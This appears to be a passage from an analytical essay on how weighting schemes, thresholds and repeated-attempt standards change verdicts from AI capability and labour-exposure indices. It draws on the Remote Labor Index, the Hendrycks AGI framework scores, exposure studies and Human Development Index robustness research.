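Another commenter defended the old weights. Mechanised farming and top hats both make up a tiny share of today's economy, so someone in 1800 who knew only those shares would conclude that neither was going to matter much, and would be badly wrong about farm machinery. Similarly, if AI that could do any remote job became almost free while human manual work stayed valuable, remote work would count for very little under weights updated to match that economy. The reply was that people in that world might not say AGI had arrived, since AI still couldn't do most of what people then did for a living. Old weights could also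 count ordinary software as AGI if it gradually took over half of today's tasks over fifty years.

Old weights are better for judging how much a technology will change the economy as it stands at the time of the forecast. They also keep the standard fixed, so an AI can't fail merely because its success lowered the price of the work it does. But they have a serious fault for judging general capability, because they can make a narrow technology look general if most people do one kind of work, as the farm example shows.

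Farm machinery can't do the jobs that former farm workers moved into. Mazeika and colleagues make a similar point about electronic calculators, which replaced people who did arithmetic for a living but couldn't do the new jobs those people took. They expect that an AI able to automate all current remote work, without being tailored to the test, would probably have the general skills to do new jobs as they arise. An evaluator can check this by adding new kinds of work to the index as they appear. Doing well on them without special preparation is better evidence of generality than a high score on work from a fixed date. A low score with current weights is harder to interpret, because people tend to keep getting paid for whatever AI does badly.

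### A fixed date in a forecast

In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) considers how long it will take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them, with each task weighted by its economic value in a fixed year, 2020. Davidson's shorter summary, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, uses values from 2022. An online *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives a median of 3.6 years for getting from 20% to 100% and a median date of 2045 for AGI.

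The weights don't affect when AI reaches 100%, for the same reason that they don't affect the verdict of Hendrycks and colleagues, but they do affect when it reaches 20%. If we exclude trades and transport from the invented economy because they are physical work, an AI that could do 90% of software work and nothing else would reach 28.2% with the old wage shares but 12.0% with the new ones. Using current weights could therefore delay the measured start of the takeoff and make it look faster, even if the technology developed in the same way.

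Davidson's method also needs a fixed scale. Davidson's best guess was that training an AGI would take 10,000 times as much effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) as training AI at the 20% mark, and Davidson filled in the requirements for every percentage in between. If the weights were kept current, the same system could pass 20% and later drop below it as its work became cheaper, so no fixed amount of compute would correspond to 20%.

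### Why cheap work loses its weight

The shift in the invented economy's wage bills isn't far-fetched. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, model production as a set of tasks that are all necessary, so that a lot of one can't make up for a lack of another. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how readily producers switch between tasks when prices change. In a model of this kind, if a task's price relative to the others falls to a fraction r of what it was, spending on it relative to the others is multiplied by

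r^(1 − σ)

Suppose software work, which starts with 25.7% of spending, becomes 90% cheaper relative to everything else, so that r is 0.1.

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Software's new share of spending (%) |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 6.5 |
| 0.5 | 9.9 |
| 1 | 25.7 |
| 2 | 77.6 |

Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, drawing on studies of how firms substitute between capital and labour. Whenever σ is below 1, cheap work loses its share of spending even though the economy uses more of it. (The household that switched from beef to chicken had a σ of about 1.6, so the opposite happens with goods that easily replace each other.)

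Computers seem to fit the pattern. In US private business, the share of income paid for computers rose to about 4.3% in the dot-com boom and has since fallen to 3.0%, although computing power has grown enormously. An index based on current spending would show computers becoming less important since 2000.

Jones and Tonetti also estimated what would have happened if American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950 but their machines had kept improving. Capital's share of income would have fallen to roughly zero by 2023, compared with the actual 42%. At least 87% of productivity growth would also have disappeared, although that figure falls to 57% if σ is 0.1. The results are preliminary, and they also depend on how quickly machines took over tasks, which Jones and Tonetti measured by having an OpenAI research tool list the tasks in each industry and label them decade by decade.

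A technology's share of spending is therefore a poor guide to how much work it does. In computer and electronics manufacturing, machines recently did more than 85% of the listed tasks, but capital received 46% of the industry's income in 2017. In retail, machines did about half the tasks and capital received 26%. Jones and Tonetti count tasks equally to measure how far automation has spread, because the productivity terms in their model already account for differences in importance. They use cost shares to work out how much improvements in machines have contributed to growth.

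In an extreme case, machines become infinitely productive at work that now accounts for a third of the economy. If the elasticity of substitution (σ) is 0.3, output rises by less than a fifth, because the remaining work limits it. The automated work's share of spending falls to zero, so a capability index that updated its weights to match spending would give an AI no credit for doing that work.

Wage shares have a further problem, which is that they leave out whatever employers pay for AI. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, a chapter for the US National Bureau of Economic Research, models an economy in which computers can in principle do all work and computing power keeps growing. Wages stay above zero, because employing a person saves the computing power it would take to replace them. But labour's share of income can be no larger than

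H / (Q + H)

where Q is the economy's computing power and H is the amount needed to reproduce everybody's work. If Q is 99 times H, workers receive at most 1% of income, and their share approaches zero as Q grows. Wage-share weights would still sum to one, but they would only describe how people divide a tiny part of the economy's income.

An AI in Restrepo's model can do everything, so it scores 100% with any weights unless it must also do the work more cheaply than a person. With that requirement, it fails on some work. People might keep jobs in the arts or hospitality, for example, if their wages were too low to justify using computing power instead. If most of the remaining pay went to such jobs, the current-period index could be low even though machines did nearly everything else.

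One remedy is to count payments for AI alongside wages. The forum commenter who preferred current weights expected AI to receive more than half of all income once it could do most work. Restrepo's economy meets that condition, because the share of income that goes to computing power approaches 100%. Machines that stopped spreading to new tasks in 1950 would not meet it, however good they became. In the long run, income shares might distinguish a general technology from a narrow one like farm machinery. But they are little help for judging a new model, because they depend on how widely people have adopted it and what they pay for it.

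### Autoflation

The Remote Labor Index includes a measure that is a true price index, with no need for the analogy. Since each project comes with a professional's price, one can ask how much less the whole collection would cost if clients used AI wherever it was good enough and cheaper. Mazeika and colleagues call the percentage fall "autoflation":

autoflation = 1 − Σ (cheapest acceptable price) / Σ (human price)

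A project's cheapest acceptable price is the lower of the human price and the cost of the cheapest AI that completes it. A failed attempt counts as infinitely expensive, so the human price applies if every AI fails. The bundle contains one of each project at both dates. Autoflation is therefore 100% minus the Laspeyres index.

Other results in the same paper imply that autoflation was between about 1.1% and 4.6% in October 2025. Manus completed six projects worth a total of $1,720, at a cost of at most $30 each, so the saving was at least $1,540 out of $143,991. The agents' combined earnings, including those from a second test of GPT-5, were $6,626, and the saving could approach that only if no two agents completed the same project.

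Because autoflation uses the cheapest AI for each project, it describes the available AI systems as a group and can't be used to judge any one of them. A new model can raise autoflation but never lower it. Zhu's 2026 price index also tracks how AI is getting cheaper, but it follows the quality-adjusted price of a model's output, whereas autoflation follows the price of finished work.

Like any Laspeyres index, autoflation ignores changes in what clients buy. Suppose the bundle is one $100 logo and one $900 floor plan, and AI becomes able to make the logo for $10. The bundle's cost falls from $1,000 to $910, so autoflation is 9%. Clients may respond by ordering ten logos for every floor plan. That new bundle would have cost $1,900 at human prices and now costs $1,000, so a Paasche index falls 47% and the Fisher index falls 31%.

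The prices also don't share a base date. Each comes from when the freelancer did the job, mostly within the previous five years, and Mazeika and colleagues didn't adjust them for inflation. A job from several years ago therefore gets slightly less weight than an identical recent one.

A bigger omission is the cost of checking which attempts succeeded, which the formula leaves out along with the cost of failures. Reviewers took 11.4 minutes on average to judge an AI's work, or about 46 hours for one agent's attempts at 240 projects. A client would have had to spend those 46 hours to find the six projects Manus completed, and would have saved at most $1,720, or less than $38 per hour of checking. The reviewers also had a professional's finished version for comparison, which a real client wouldn't have.

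On the public leaderboard, Scale Labs now defines a measure called "cost savings" instead. It takes the percentage an agent saves on each project and averages these percentages over all projects, with a failure counting as 0%. With the same logo and floor plan, the two measures can differ widely:

| What the AI completes | Cost savings (%) | Autoflation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The $100 logo, for $10 | 45 | 9 |
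| The $900 floor plan, for $90 | 45 | 81 |
| Both | 90 | 90 |

Cost savings gives every project the same weight, while autoflation weights each by its human price. A plain average of price ratios is an old method called the Carli index. The IMF recounts that the economist John Maynard Keynes criticised unweighted indices like this one because they don't account for how important each product is in people's budgets. Autoflation is more useful to a client who wants to know how much work a budget will buy, except that it leaves out the cost of checking. Cost savings is better for describing a typical project, and a few very expensive projects can't dominate it. It also applies to a single agent, so it can be used to compare models.

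In 2025, AI attempts cost $2.34 on average, so an agent's cost savings were bound to be close to the share of projects it completed. The later tests of Claude Fable 5 had a $150 spending limit, so completing a $200 project could save as little as 25%. This meant a model could complete more projects and save less. For example, an agent that completes 30% of projects almost for free has cost savings of about 30%, while one that completes 40% and saves 60% on each has cost savings of only 24%.

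## Setting the threshold and judging cases close to it

Deciding whether an AI counts as generally capable requires comparing its index score with a threshold. The four ways of weighting the invented economy give the same AI scores from 44.0% to 61.5%, so the choice among them affects the decision only if the threshold falls within that range.

| Threshold (%) | Weightings under which the AI passes |
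|---|---|
| 40 | all four |
| 45 | task count, wage share, groups equal |
| 50 | task count, wage share |
| 55 | task count |
| 65 | none |

The choice among these weightings changes the result at a threshold of 50%, but not at 40% or 65%. Moving just 1.1 percentage points of weight from software to trades and transport lowers the wage-share index from 50.9% to just under 50%, so the AI no longer passes at that threshold. At a threshold of 85%, the AI would pass only if software had at least 75% of the weight, even if office administration got all the rest, and nobody is likely to defend such a weighting.

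### Why full marks make the weights irrelevant

Hendrycks and colleagues avoid the problem by requiring 100%. The proof that this works takes only a few lines. Because the weights sum to one, the distance between the index and full marks is

1 − I = Σ wᵢ(1 − sᵢ)

No score exceeds 1, so none of the terms on the right is negative, and they add up to zero only if each one is zero. For any positive weights, that requires every score to be 1.

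A weighted arithmetic mean lies between the lowest score and the highest. The invented AI's lowest score is 10% and its highest is 90%, so it passes any threshold up to 10% and fails any threshold above 90%, whatever the weights. For thresholds in between, whether it passes depends on the weights.

The weights start to matter again as soon as the threshold drops below 100%. To pass a threshold T, an AI needs a score on each component of at least

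1 − (1 − T)/wᵢ

With T at 95%, a component with 20% of the weight needs a score of at least 75%. A component with 10% needs at least 50%, and one with 5% can score zero.

A standard of full marks is also hard to test. An AI that answers each question correctly 99.9% of the time, with independent errors, has a 90% chance of a perfect score on 100 questions but only a 37% chance on 1,000. Its chance of passing therefore depends on the number of questions, though not on how they are weighted.

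### An average, a minimum or a share of passes

A threshold can apply to an average, as it has for most of the running example. It can also be a minimum that every component has to reach. A third option is to set a pass mark for each component and require the components that reach it to make up some share of the total weight. Here are all three for the invented economy, with the third at two different pass marks:

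| Standard | By task count | By labour share | By wage share | Groups equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of at least 50% | pass (61.5) | fail (44.0) | pass (50.9) | fail (48.0) |
| At least 50% in every group | fail | fail | fail | fail |
| Groups scoring at least 50% have at least half the weight | pass (60.0) | fail (40.0) | fail (42.9) | fail (40.0) |
| Groups scoring at least 40% have at least half the weight | pass (75.0) | pass (50.0) | pass (64.3) | pass (60.0) |

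The minimum is the only one of these aggregation rules that doesn't need weights. It suits a claim that AI could run everything without people, though the result depends on how finely the evaluator divides the work.

The share of passes suits claims about occupations, such as "AI can do the core of most people's jobs". It needs both weights and a pass mark, and in this economy the pass mark matters more. Lowering it from 50% to 40% means that management and law, where the AI scores exactly 40%, now pass, and three of the four verdicts change. With labour-share weights, the passing groups then have exactly half the weight, so the verdict depends on whether the rule requires "at least half" or "more than half".

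This standard also doesn't count most progress. With a pass mark of 40%, a rise in the AI's management and law score from 40% to 90% would not change its result, but a rise from 39% to 40% would add that group's entire weight. The average counts every gain in proportion to its size.

### Success once or every time

Every task score already has its own threshold, because someone had to decide what counts as being able to do the task. An AI that succeeds once in four attempts can do the task in one sense, but an employer who can't check the results will probably want it to succeed every time.

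*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. One question shows coffee mugs and asks how many in the foreground have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, and given four chances they got at least one success in every family. But when they had to be right consistently across repeated attempts and variants, they averaged only 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest on this measure, according to Faisal (2026) in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*.

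At a 90% threshold, all five models pass on single tries. At least three must fail on consistency, because the average would otherwise be above 85.8%.

Part of the drop is arithmetic. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets four answers in a row right 0.97⁴, or 88.5%, of the time. The drop is much larger for weaker models. Twelve models from three companies succeeded at least once on 98.5% to 100% of families, but succeeded consistently on only 18.6% to 92.4%. These models would look nearly identical on a test that required only one success per family.

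The questions aren't a fair sample of easy work, though. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries and a failure would look absurd to people. Visual perception accounts for 73% of the wrong answers, so models may be much more reliable at routine work with text. The exam also uses single questions rather than long jobs.

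In the invented economy, the choice between these standards matters more than the weights. Suppose each score is the success rate on every task in its group, and that attempts are independent.

| Capability index (%) | By task count | By labour share | By wage share | Groups equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one success in four attempts | 87.7 | 76.1 | 81.1 | 79.3 |
| Success on a single attempt | 61.5 | 44.0 | 50.9 | 48.0 |
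| Four successes in four attempts | 31.6 | 14.2 | 21.7 | 18.6 |

The AI passes a threshold of one half with every weighting in the first row and with none in the last. This is an extreme case. If the AI always succeeded at 90% of software tasks and always failed at the other 10%, and likewise in the other groups, all three rows would be the same. Real systems are somewhere in between, so an evaluator has to run each task more than once to find out where a given system falls.

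Which standard is right depends mostly on how hard it is to check the results. A programmer with good automatic tests can let an AI try four times and keep the version that works, but a patient given four diagnoses can't test them all to find the right one. Whichever standard is used should also apply to people, because a skilled worker who succeeds 97% of the time will still fail at least once in four attempts about one time in nine.

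### Counting workers above a line

Studies of how AI affects jobs often count the workers in occupations that score above a threshold. This count applies the share-of-passes standard with labour-share weights. In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) measured how much such a count changes with the method.

The study measured exposure, which isn't the same as capability. A task counts as exposed if access to AI could cut the time it takes by at least half without lowering quality. An AI can save a worker that much time without being able to do the task alone. Seven openly available models read the descriptions of 18,796 tasks in O*NET and judged each one, but no AI attempted the tasks. High exposure also doesn't mean that employers have adopted AI or that anyone will lose a job.

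A task scores 1 if a general AI system alone could deliver the time saving, ½ if the saving would require extra software, deeper integration with a company's systems or the ability to interpret images, and 0 if no such saving is possible. An occupation's score is the average of its task scores, weighted by the estimated time workers spend on each task.

Mouchel and colleagues compared four versions of the index. In two, the models also received news and research passages, facts about the workplace and instructions to break each task into steps. In two, the researchers fitted the weight of each model's judgement so that the combined scores would match how people actually use Anthropic's Claude. These are the numbers of US workers in occupations that score above 0.5:

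| Workers above 0.5 (millions) | Models weighted equally | Weights fitted to Claude use |
|---|---|---|
| Task and occupation descriptions only | 69.0 | 49.9 |
| With the extra material | 39.0 | 30.1 |

The share of American workers in exposed occupations is 52.8% in the first version and 23.0% in the last. The claim that most American workers are in exposed occupations is true only in the first of the four versions.

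A much smaller change also moved the count. Only 7.6% of the tasks in the fitting data had any recorded Claude use, and a zero could mean either that AI can't help or that people use another product. The researchers therefore gave a zero less influence on the fit when the seven models rated the task as exposed. When they gave every task full influence instead, the count fell 13%, from 30.1 to 26.2 million. The average task score fell about 4%, from 0.250 to 0.239, and the index agreed with Claude use across occupations almost exactly as well as before. The count fell more sharply because many workers are in occupations just above the threshold.

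The largest effect came from the half credit for tasks that need extra software or vision. The next table compares the fitted index to an older benchmark that Eloundou and colleagues made with GPT-4 in 2023.

| Credit for these tasks | Benchmark: average exposure | Benchmark: workers above 0.5 (millions) | Fitted index: average exposure | Fitted index: workers above 0.5 (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
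| 0 | 0.146 | 5.5 | 0.172 | 8.6 |
| ¼ | 0.249 | 10.5 | 0.214 | 16.8 |
| ½ | 0.352 | 36.2 | 0.256 | 30.1 |
| ¾ | 0.454 | 61.5 | 0.298 | 38.0 |
| 1 | 0.557 | 74.1 | 0.341 | 45.0 |

Raising the credit for partially exposed tasks from ¼ to ½ increases the benchmark's average exposure by about 40% but more than triples its count of workers in occupations above the 0.5 threshold. The count rises so much because an occupation made up entirely of these tasks scores exactly the credit they get, so a credit of ½ puts it at the threshold. An occupation then scores above 0.5 whenever its fully exposed share is larger than its unexposed share, however small both are. The benchmark puts 41.4% of tasks in the partially exposed class, so many occupations probably score close to 0.5.

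Which index gives the higher count of exposed workers also depends on the credit. The fitted index gives a lower count than the benchmark when the credit is ½ and a higher count when it is ¼. Mouchel and colleagues argue that no data can determine the right credit, because it depends on how much a possible but unbuilt tool should count today.

The benchmark's headline results showed how much a threshold can matter. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (Schaal, 2025) reports that the benchmark's working paper used the same scores to estimate that AI would affect 80% of US workers, but that only 19% would have at least half of their tasks affected.

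### Countries in the wrong category

Until its revision in 2010, the Human Development Index sorted countries into low (below 0.5), medium (0.5 to 0.8) and high development (0.8 and above). Wolff, Chong and Auffhammer's 2011 paper *Classification, Detection and Consequences of Data Error* estimated how many of 99 countries were in the wrong category.

They first compared the published index for each past year with what the same formula gave on corrected statistics, to see how far data revisions tended to move each country's figure. From this they calculated the chance that a country's true value was on the other side of a cut-off. They repeated the calculation for changes of formula by applying all three formulas used since 1990 to the same data.

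| Country | Index, 2006 | Category | Chance of wrong category, data revisions (%) | Chance of wrong category, formula changes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Niger | 0.311 | low | 0.0 | 6.9 |
| Togo | 0.495 | low | 45.0 | 47.5 |
| Uganda | 0.502 | medium | 46.2 | 49.3 |
| Brazil | 0.792 | medium | 37.4 | 46.1 |
| Mauritius | 0.800 | high | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Costa Rica | 0.841 | high | 0.1 | 36.8 |
| Norway | 0.965 | high | 0.0 | 0.0 |

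Adding up these chances for all 99 countries gives an expected 10.4 countries misclassified because of data revisions (11%) and 20.7 because of formula changes (21%). Togo and Uganda were in different categories although they differed by only 0.007.

The cut-offs caused the most errors. The index's publishers had changed the formula but kept the cut-offs at 0.5 and 0.8. In 1990 the countries closest to the lower cut-off were Morocco and Egypt, at 0.49 and 0.50. The newest formula gives them 0.54 and 0.56 for that year, so Wolff and colleagues moved the lower cut-off to 0.55. They used the same method to move the upper one from 0.8 to 0.70. By the adjusted cut-offs, 34% of all countries and 45% of developing countries were in the wrong category.

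That result depends on what the adjustment is meant to preserve. A referee suggested choosing lines that keep as many countries as possible in their original category, which gives lines of 0.62 and 0.76. So 34% isn't an error rate in the same sense as the other two figures, but it shows that the standard a line represents can change while its number stays the same.

By 2006 the scores of developing countries had also bunched around 0.5 and 0.8, after being spread fairly evenly in 1990. Wolff and colleagues didn't investigate why and had no proof of manipulation, but they pointed out that countries could gain from being just below a line. The drug company Merck, for instance, offered discounts of up to 90% to countries in the low category and 75% to those in the medium one. AI developers usually gain from being just above a line instead.

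### Handling a close result

Wolff and colleagues recommended abolishing the three categories. An evaluator who has to give a yes or no can at least publish an uncertainty band with it, and call the result undecided when the band includes the threshold. If errors are roughly normal with a standard deviation of σ, the chance that the true index is above the threshold is about

Φ((I − T)/σ)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. An index near one half, based on about 280 equally weighted tasks that the AI either passes or fails, has a σ of about three points. On that basis, the wage-share index of 50.9% has only a 61% chance of truly being above one half, while the labour-share index of 44.0% has a chance of about 2%. To get a 95% band for the wage-share index that excludes one half, the evaluator would need about 13,000 tasks. Even then, the band would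 cover only luck in the choice of tasks and not disagreement about the weights.

The evaluator should fix the threshold before seeing any scores. Otherwise, someone could choose the standard that gives the verdict they want, such as an average of 40% to pass the AI or a minimum in every group to fail it. The evaluator should also fix the pass mark within each group and the number of attempts per task in advance, because these can change the verdict just as easily.

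If the scoring method changes, the threshold has to change with it. For example, if the evaluator switches from pass rates to human-normalised scores, the invented AI's index with wage-share weights rises from 50.9% to 73.7%, although its abilities are the same. The new threshold should be about 73%, by the same method that moved the lower line from 0.5 to 0.55. Leaving it at 50% would make the standard much easier to meet without anyone having decided to lower it.

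An AI should also reach the threshold again when retested. If its true index is 48% and σ is three points, it has a 25% chance of reaching 50% on one test, but only a 1.6% chance of doing so on three independent tests in a row. If a developer runs ten tests and announces only the best result, the chance that the announced score reaches 50% is 94%. The retests need new tasks, because reusing the old ones would repeat any luck in how the evaluator chose them.

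Requiring persistence delays correct verdicts. An AI with a true index of 52% passes three such tests in a row only 42% of the time. That delay does little harm when the verdict supports a marketing claim. When the verdict triggers safety rules, missing a capable system may be worse than a false alarm, so a single crossing could reasonably be enough to start precautions while the retests continue.

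## Testing whether other defensible weights reverse the verdict

Running more tests reduces the effect of luck, but it can't settle a disagreement about weights. An evaluator can still find out whether the disagreement changes the verdict. The evaluator states the claim exactly, then lists the admissible weights, meaning every weighting that someone could defend for that claim, with a reason for each. The evaluator then calculates the lowest and highest index these weights allow. If the threshold lies between them, the verdict is undecided. Otherwise it is robust, because every admissible weighting gives the same answer.

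The claim that AI can do most of the economically valuable work in the invented economy is worded, like OpenAI's charter, in a way that supports both wage-share and labour-share weights. Task-count weights and equal group weights are much harder to defend, because they depend on how someone happened to divide the work. The first two weightings give indexes of 50.9% and 44.0%, which fall on opposite sides of a one-half threshold, so the verdict at that threshold is undecided.

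When defensible weights give different verdicts, a narrower claim often settles which weights to use. The claim that AI can do work that earns most of the pay requires wage-share weights, and it is true. If the claim is instead that AI can do most of the work when every worker counts equally, it requires labour-share weights and is false.

### Mixing two kinds of weight

Someone might think that pay and number of workers both matter, and combine the two. If wage shares get a fraction m of the weight and labour shares get the rest, the index is

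44.0 + m × (50.9 − 44.0)

Before rounding, this reaches 50% when m is 7/8. The AI therefore passes only if pay counts at least seven times as much as the number of workers. If the evaluator instead mixes wage shares with equal group weights, wage shares need at least 70% of the weight.

The index for a mixture of weightings always lies between the lowest and highest indexes for those weightings, so calculating the index for each listed weighting gives the range for every possible mixture. This is also true of the geometric mean and the other power means.

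### When people agree only on limits

People who can't agree on a list of weightings may still agree on the minimum and maximum weight any component should get. *Composite indices, alternative weights, and comparison robustness* (Seth and McGillivray, 2018) bases its test on such limits because earlier work had given little guidance on which alternative weights to try.

To find the highest index within such limits, an evaluator first gives every component its minimum weight. The remaining weight goes to the component with the highest score until it reaches its maximum, then to the next highest, and so on until the weights sum to one. No other weights give a higher index, because moving weight from a higher score to a lower one always reduces it. The lowest index is found the same way, starting with the lowest score and working up.

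The ten domain scores that Hendrycks and colleagues published for GPT-4 and GPT-5 make a good test. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Adam Khoja, who co-wrote the framework, and Laura Hiscott called GPT-5 "roughly halfway to AGI" based on its 57% total (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025). To test the claim that GPT-5 was past halfway, suppose each domain may have between 5% and 15% of the weight instead of exactly 10%.

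| Domain | GPT-4's score (%) | GPT-5's score (%) | Weight for GPT-5's lowest index (%) | Weight for its highest index (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading and writing | 60 | 100 | 5 | 15 |
| Mathematics | 40 | 100 | 5 | 15 |
| General knowledge | 80 | 90 | 5 | 15 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 70 | 5 | 15 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 60 | 5 | 15 |
| Working memory | 20 | 40 | 15 | 5 |
| Memory retrieval | 40 | 40 | 15 | 5 |
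| Visual processing | 0 | 40 | 15 | 5 |
| Speed | 30 | 30 | 15 | 5 |
| Memory storage | 0 | 0 | 15 | 5 |

The minimum weight of 5% for each domain uses up half the total weight and contributes 0.05 × 570, or 28.5 points. The other half adds ten percentage points of weight to each of five domains. Giving it to the five strongest domains adds 42 points, for an index of 70.5%, and giving it to the five weakest adds 15, for an index of 43.5%. This range includes 50%, so the verdict "past halfway" depends on the choice of weights.

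The limits of 5% and 15% are only an example. Hendrycks and colleagues call their weights "one of many possible configurations" and accept that others could be reasonable, but they don't set a range. It helps to see how the result changes with the limits:

| Limits on each weight (%) | GPT-5's lowest index (%) | GPT-5's highest index (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 to 12 | 51.6 | 62.4 |
| 7 to 13 | 48.9 | 65.1 |
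| 5 to 15 | 43.5 | 70.5 |
| 0 to 20 | 30.0 | 84.0 |
| 0 to 100 | 0.0 | 100.0 |

The claim holds as long as no weight differs from 10% by more than about 2.6 percentage points. Few people could defend weights that precisely. (All these figures use the arithmetic mean. The lower exponents that Fourati prefers put GPT-5 below one half even with equal weights.)

By contrast, "GPT-5 is not yet at 100%" is robust under any positive weights.

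Khoja and Hiscott also illustrate why someone might want unequal weights. They expect ordinary research and engineering to fix most of GPT-5's weaknesses, but think memory storage needs a breakthrough. If "halfway" means that half the difficulty is behind us, memory storage should probably count for more than a tenth of the score. GPT-5's score would fall to one half if memory storage had 21% of the weight and the other nine domains shared the rest equally.

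Khoja also estimates a 50% chance that some company will release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. Suppose a model gets full marks in nine domains and 60% in the tenth. With equal weights it scores 96% and passes. If the tenth domain's weight could be anywhere from 5% to 15%, the model's score could range from 98% down to 94%, so whether it fulfilled the forecast would depend on that weight.

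### Newer models and missing scores

In August 2026, the framework's website listed no models newer than GPT-5, although much stronger ones were available. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd guessed that GPT-5.4 would do better, especially on memory, with software that let it work as an agent, but he strongly doubted that it would reach 100%.

A model that matched GPT-5 in the other nine domains would need a memory storage score of about 43% for its lowest index to reach 50% with weights between 5% and 15%. With the 30% that Fourati imagined for a successor, its lowest index would be 48%.

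Todd also guessed that even a score of 100% wouldn't be enough for AGI, because some abilities are hard to test. An evaluator can treat these abilities like untested physical work, letting their scores be anything from 0 to 1. If they have a total weight of u, and the index for everything else is I, the full index lies between (1 − u) × I and (1 − u) × I + u.

This matters for GPT-6 Astra, since the AGI Society found that nobody had directly evaluated it on some of the abilities that researchers have proposed as parts of general intelligence. The five scores that OpenAI reported for Astra, from 41.4% to 97.6%, give an index between 58.7% and 72.9% if each test has 10% to 30% of the weight. "Above one half" is robust for these five tests. But once untested abilities get more than about 15% of the weight, the lowest possible index falls below one half. (The five tests also have different scales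 and leave out a lot, so their average was never a measure of generality.)

### GPT-5 against GPT-4

GPT-5 scores higher than GPT-4 in seven of the ten domains and the same in the other three, so no weights can put GPT-4 ahead. The two models tie only if all the weight goes to those three domains, which are memory storage, memory retrieval and speed.

The same is true of the 47 narrower abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues score within the domains, so changing the weights inside a domain can't reverse the order either. Stretching or squeezing a domain's scale doesn't affect dominance, because the higher score stays higher.

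The size of GPT-5's lead does depend on the weights. Applying the bounding procedure to the differences between the two models' scores gives the range of that lead and ensures that both models get the same weights. Calculating a separate range for each model can wrongly suggest that GPT-4 might be ahead. With weights between 0% and 20%, GPT-4's index can be as high as 50% and GPT-5's as low as 30%, but no single set of weights produces both.

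If each domain's weight can vary between 5% and 15%, GPT-5's lead over GPT-4 ranges from 18 to 42 points. Whether GPT-5 more than doubles GPT-4's score also depends on the weights. It does in the published totals, 57% and 27%, but if knowledge, reading and writing, working memory, memory retrieval and speed get 15% each and the other domains get 5% each, the totals are 58.5% and 36.5%.

Two equal leads on an index can differ in whether other weights would reverse them. *Rank Robustness of Composite Indices* (Foster, McGillivray and Seth, 2009) shows this with 2004 figures from the Human Development Index, which predate the index's change to a geometric mean. Australia was ahead of Sweden by about 0.006, and Ireland was ahead of Canada by the same amount. Australia was higher on all three measures, so no weights could reverse its lead. Ireland was behind on one measure, and moving five percentage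 points of weight from education and five from income to health put Canada ahead.

Across all 177 countries, 69.8% of the 15,576 possible comparisons were fully robust in this way, but among the top ten countries only 4 of the 45 were. If the three measures were unrelated, one country in a pair would beat the other on all three only 25% of the time. The share is much higher because health, education and income tend to rise together. An index can therefore have stable rankings simply because its components carry much the same information. Foster, McGillivray and Seth (2013), in *Composite Indices*, also examined this link in an index of economic freedom and one of environmental performance, and considered what it implies about redundant components.

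If the ten components were unrelated, one system would dominate the other, scoring higher on all ten, in only about 0.2% of comparisons. Dominance is more common among AIs because newer models tend to improve at many things at once, but it is probably rare between leading models of the same age that have different strengths.

### Why "all weights" is too strict

Foster and colleagues call agreement under every possible weighting "quite demanding". Requiring it is nearly useless for testing whether an AI passes a threshold. GPT-5 has domain scores of both 0% and 100%, so putting all the weight on one of those domains can reverse the verdict for any threshold in between. Such extreme weights aren't defensible, though, since nobody would judge whether an AI is generally capable by, for example, its speed alone.

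Picking a few alternatives by hand can also easily make the test too lax. Suppose an evaluator doubles the weight of each domain in turn, relative to the other nine. GPT-5's index then ranges from 51.8% to 60.9%. All ten values are above 50%, and a report could truthfully say so. But doubling the weights of the three weakest domains together gives 49.2%. Changing one weight at a time misses the case where several weak domains are more important than the evaluator assumed.

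Foster, McGillivray and Seth (2012), in a revised *Rank Robustness of Composite Indices*, propose a way to set how far the weights can move from the original ones. An evaluator keeps a share 1 − ε of the original weights and lets a critic distribute the remaining share, ε, in any way. If ε is 0, only the original weights are allowed, and if it is 1, every weighting is. With three equally weighted components and an ε of ¼, each component gets between 25% and 50% of the weight.

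They measure the robustness of a comparison by the largest ε at which it still holds. Let A be the leader's margin with the original weights, and B the largest margin by which it trails on any single component. The critic does the most damage by putting everything on that component, so the comparison holds as long as (1 − ε)A − εB is at least zero. The largest ε is therefore

A / (A + B)

An evaluator can use the same formula for a threshold, by treating it as a rival that scores exactly T on every component.

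| Verdict | Margin A (points) | Largest opposing margin B (points) | Largest ε (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented AI passes one half by wage share | 0.9 | 40 | 2.1 |
| Invented AI fails one half by labour share | 6 | 40 | 13.0 |
| GPT-5 is past halfway | 7 | 50 | 12.3 |
| GPT-5 is ahead of GPT-4 | 30 | 0 | 100 |

The wage-share verdict holds only if the critic controls no more than 2.1% of the weight. It is much less robust than the labour-share verdict, though both are correct for their own weights.

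This measure is also less sensitive to small scoring errors than a simple check for dominance. Testers score the domains by hand, and a different tester might have given GPT-4 31% for speed instead of 30%. GPT-5 would then no longer dominate GPT-4, but the largest ε would fall only from 100% to about 97%.

No value of ε is correct in general, because it expresses how much confidence people have in the original weights. They should agree on it before they see the scores. When they know more about particular components, it is better to set separate limits for each. For a claim about the whole economy, for example, physical work needs a minimum weight, but the limits don't need to let office administration take all the weight.

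### Drawing weights at random

Another approach is to draw thousands of random sets of weights and count how often the verdict changes. If every possible set of weights is equally likely, GPT-5 scores above one half in 77% of draws. If each weight must also be between 5% and 15%, it does so in about 99%.

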